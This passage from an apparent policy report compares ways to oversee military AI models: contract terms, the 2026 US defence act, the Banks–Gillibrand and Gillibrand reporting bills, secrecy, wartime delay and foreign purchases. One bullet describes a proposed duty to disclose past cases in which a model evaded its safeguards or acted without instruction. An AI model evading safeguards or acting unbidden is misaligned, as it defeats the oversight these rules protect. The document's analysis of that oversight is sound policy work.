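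Goussac and Boulanin also describe why this is hard. Traditional procurement assumes a finished product with fixed requirements. The F-35 fighter went from concept in the mid-1990s to first delivery in 2011, while AI suppliers have product cycles of weeks or months and may keep updating a model after the sale. Engineers often can't explain why a model fails, so buyers need their own capacity to check suppliers' claims. The study is evidence that contracts could enforce safety, but weaker evidence that they do, because it was difficult to establish how states carry out their commitments on responsible AI within faster procurement. It also leaves out support work such as logistics and personnel, although a general-purpose model bought for that work may be just as dangerous if stolen.

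The 2026 defence act already contains some of this. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the Pentagon must write a security framework for AI and apply it to contractors through procurement rules or similar means, weighing the benefits against the harm from delay. It must also finish a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A version of Model B used by 40 specialists to plan cyberattacks would therefore fall outside the mandatory assessment, though it might be the department's most dangerous model.

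A contract is also only as strict as the buyer wants. Hegseth wrote in his January strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The same month, the Pentagon used its buying power to demand that suppliers allow "any lawful use", which loosened their limits. Third parties, such as patients at a hospital attacked using a stolen model, would usually have no right to enforce the contract's safety terms.

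#### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand would make some contract duties compulsory. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the 18-page bill, which would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue the regulations. Companies would have to:

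- describe their security measures and disclose who has access to model weights and training
- report national security incidents, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours of discovering them
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being told to
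- certify at least every 90 days that what they have told the Pentagon is still accurate and complete

Whether the bill covers a company depends on the size of its business with the Pentagon, not on the capability or purpose of its models. A small firm with a $20 million contract could supply an extremely capable Model B and report nothing. The four companies that won contracts worth up to $200 million in 2025 might qualify, depending on whether the regulations count the maximum value or the money spent. The bill is most useful against theft, which a safety test before delivery can't detect, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether a model can help make a pathogen.

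Gillibrand's June bill has a similar reporting rule without the $100 million minimum. It would cover any supplier of a model that the defense secretary designates as frontier AI. Suppliers would have to report worrying behaviour, including newly discovered abilities related to chemical or biological weapons. The Pentagon would have to pass each incident on to the armed services committees within seven days.

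As of October 2026 the Banks–Gillibrand bill had not passed, and like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill it will lapse with the current Congress unless it does. Its most likely route into law is the annual defence bill. On Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described a version written into that legislation. A much weaker House amendment on the same subject, offered by Ronny Jackson of Texas, calls for voluntary guidance and a report to Congress by July 2028 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). A House subcommittee draft would set up a Pentagon programme to track AI incidents, but the law firm Wiley says in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* that it is unclear who would have to report. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*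 that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version had cleared only committee.

### Models A and B under each design

| Design or bill | Defence-tuned copy of Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer duties, with military use exempt | Developer tests the new weights and protects them | Covered if a company supplies it; doubtful if the ministry trains it |
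| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Covered above 10^26 operations; developer must take part but needn't pass | Same for a company's model; unclear for a department's own |
| Security-cleared unit | Unit retests it and compares it with the public version | Unit tests it from scratch, if the ministry declares it |
| Independent advisory board | Board can ask what changed; minister can reject its advice | Same, if the board knows the model exists |
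| Time-limited waivers | Army may use it before tests finish, until the deadline or next big change | Same; the notice may be the first that legislators hear of it |
| Contract conditions | Supplier must deliver new test results | Strong leverage over a supplier; none if the ministry trains it |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Developer reports incidents if its deals are big enough | Same; a small supplier or the ministry itself reports nothing |

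A Model B that the ministry trains itself and never discloses is a problem for every design. A duty to declare any model above a capability threshold, like the duty to declare a defence laboratory's sarin, would partly solve it. The ministry could declare the model secretly to a cleared unit or a legislative committee, without saying what it is for. The ministry could still break the rule, as Syria did with its chemical weapons, but its officials would then be hiding the model unlawfully, which is riskier for them than not volunteering information.

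### Secrecy

Developer duties expose few military secrets when the model is tested before military data goes into it. They work less well for a copy that has already learned from classified records, because civilian testers without clearance can't be allowed to question it freely. Cleared testers can, and using them adds only a few people to those who already know the secrets. A board that publishes its findings creates a greater risk of exposure. One possible compromise, based on managed access, is for the ministry to disconnect its databases and mission tools before an inspection, but the inspectors would then learn less about what the complete system can do.

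Waiver notices reveal that a system exists even when the details are in an annex, and sometimes even that is too much to disclose. Contract conditions reveal the least because everything stays between the buyer and supplier. The two Senate bills would create new secrets that foreign spies would want, since the Energy Department could end up holding the weights of several leading models and the Pentagon would hold lists of who can access them.

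### Wartime delay

Safety testing could delay urgent updates to military models. If an enemy starts jamming an army's drones in a new way, engineers might be able to retrain the model that guides them in three days but need three weeks for a full set of safety tests. Goussac and Boulanin note that Ukraine's experience makes this worry realistic, because adversaries can cancel out an advantage from AI within months. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no emergency clause, so a contractor that retrained a large model would presumably have to deal with the Energy Department before the model could be used. A cleared unit could shorten the delay by testing the most dangerous abilities on the first day and the rest after the model is in use. An advisory board wouldn't cause a delay, and a ministry can write an emergency exception into a contract.

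Waivers suit this case best, but they can become routine, as the exception for military aircraft signals did. A report to legislators makes that easier to notice. Ten waivers in a year for the same reason are more likely to result from a shortage of testers than from an emergency.

### Capture by the agency overseen

An overseer is captured when it starts to serve the interests of the body it is meant to check. Contract conditions are the most exposed to this because the buyer is also the assessor, and an official who has promised a new tool by a certain date will be reluctant to fail it. The Banks–Gillibrand reports would go to the same department. Gillibrand's June bill is better in this respect because incidents would also be reported to Congress, although members of the armed services committees often represent areas with military bases and defence contractors. Sending the reports to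 a second committee, such as one on commerce or homeland security, would help.

A cleared unit depends on the agencies for clearances and often for staff, and a board depends on whoever appoints its members. A civilian regulator that supervises developers has little to do with the ministry, so the ministry is less likely to capture it, but the developers might capture it instead. These problems are a reason not to rely on a single assessor, particularly for Model B, though none of them rules out a design.

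### Models bought from another country

A small European country's defence ministry is more likely to buy the tuned copy of Model A from an American company than to build a Model B. The EU's duties on models apply to any developer that has placed the model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also covers exports, but the developer would get the test report, and the bill does not entitle a foreign buyer to see it. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would give a company 72 hours to tell the Pentagon that someone had stolen its model's weights, but it states no duty to warn an ally running the same model.

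The other designs depend on what the supplier and its government will allow. A cleared unit in the buying country may lack clearance from the supplier's country, or may have access to the model only through the supplier's cloud. A board can question its own minister, who may not know how the company trained the model. Legislators can grant a waiver from their own tests, but they can't make a foreign company explain why it needs one. A large buyer could demand test results in its contract, while a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Several small countries could agree on requirements and negotiate together, which fits SIPRI's recommendation to bring procurement into international talks on military AI.

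The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by allowing governments to send the most dangerous chemicals only to other members. Both governments must normally notify the treaty organisation at least 30 days before a transfer. An AI agreement could require the two governments to exchange the hash of the model's weights, the results of tests already done and a record of the changes made for the customer. The buyer's testers would then know which results still applied, and both governments would know whom to warn if a copy went missing.
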